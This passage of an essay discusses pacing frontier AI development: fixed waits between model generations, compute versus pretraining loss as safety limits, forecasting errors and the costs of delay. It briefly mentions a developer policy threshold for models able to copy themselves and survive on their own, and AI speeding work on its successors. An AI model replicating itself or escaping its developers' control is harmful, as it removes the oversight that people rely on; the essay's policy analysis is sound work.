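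The main purpose of a 90-day wait is to keep each new model from immediately speeding up work on its successor, and a fixed delay does this whether or not anyone has forecast the model's abilities correctly. The wait would also give testers time to run thorough versions of tests they already have, but it would not have been long enough to discover step-by-step prompting, which researchers published about two years after GPT-3.

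The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He wants the car to stop, and describes Anthropic's offer as slowing down to 85. As an optimistic case, he supposes that AI needs six more generations of models after it starts improving itself. Over six generations, waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while waits of 90 days would add up to almost a year and a half.

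### When compute is the wrong unit

A safety margin in compute protects against growth in compute, but much of the recent progress has come from other sources. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. Almost all the progress in that period came from later training and from models that reason before they answer, so a rule that measured only pretraining would have missed almost all of it.

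Loss has nevertheless been proposed as a shared limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in November and argued that developers should use them to compare models and set safety standards. Developers would agree on a series of limits and cross each one only when they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss accounts for better training methods, because they also lower the loss.

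Jared Kaplan, who worked out the scaling laws of January 2020 and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered with the company's own curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

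Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tries to measure that gap. It fits an index of the abilities of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their loss and release date. At the same loss, newer models gained 6.9 points a year on the index, while the best open models gained 13.3 overall. If the most advanced closed models behave the same way, freezing loss would cut the pace of progress by about half at most. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over fully, because developers who could not lower their loss would put more effort into everything else.

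OpenAI's figures also show how quickly a margin can shrink when a trend changes. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A developer that had set a limit 0.05 below its current loss would have had 27 months to prepare at the old rate, but would have less than four months at the new rate.

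Even an agreed limit on loss would not solve the problem that GPT-3 posed. As Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked about OpenAI's chart, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A developer can use loss or compute to decide when to test, but to find out what the finished system can do, the developer still has to test it with the best prompts, tools and later training available.

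### What a wide margin costs

Forecasts can also overestimate. OpenAI's compute trend overestimated GPT-3's training compute by a factor of 280, and researchers in 2016 predicted dates that were too early for several games and robot skills. Developers have also been too cautious about particular abilities. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive on its own. In October 2024 the company decided that the levels of this ability it had first considered did not justify those safeguards. Its revised policy instead called for more tests and faster preparation of stronger safeguards if a model reached those levels.

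These errors do not cancel out the underestimates, because one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If reaching a dangerous level unprepared would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, then a delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of reaching that level is above 1%. The margin then depends on the worst few forecasts and hardly at all on the average error. The argument is weak because nobody can measure the figure of 100. Someone who puts it at 5 would accept a risk of up to 17% and a much narrower margin.

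Delay has drawbacks. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, partly to study misuse, and had seen no strong evidence of it by the time it released the full model. During those months, outside researchers had to do without the largest version, although more than five groups told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. In a close race, a developer that delays can also lose ground to competitors. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

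Anthropic similarly argues in its policy that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Since February 2026 it has therefore separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about such limits is better than leaving in place promises that a company won't follow, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

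Competition is a reason to impose the same margin on every leading developer, as Amodei wants a law to do. It is a weaker reason to avoid frequent testing, because development can continue while tests run. A developer could run quick automated tests at every doubling of compute and save the slow, thorough ones for larger steps or for when scores start to change. For GPT-3, a few thousand addition problems at each model size would have been enough to detect the improvement in addition, if someone had thought to test for it.
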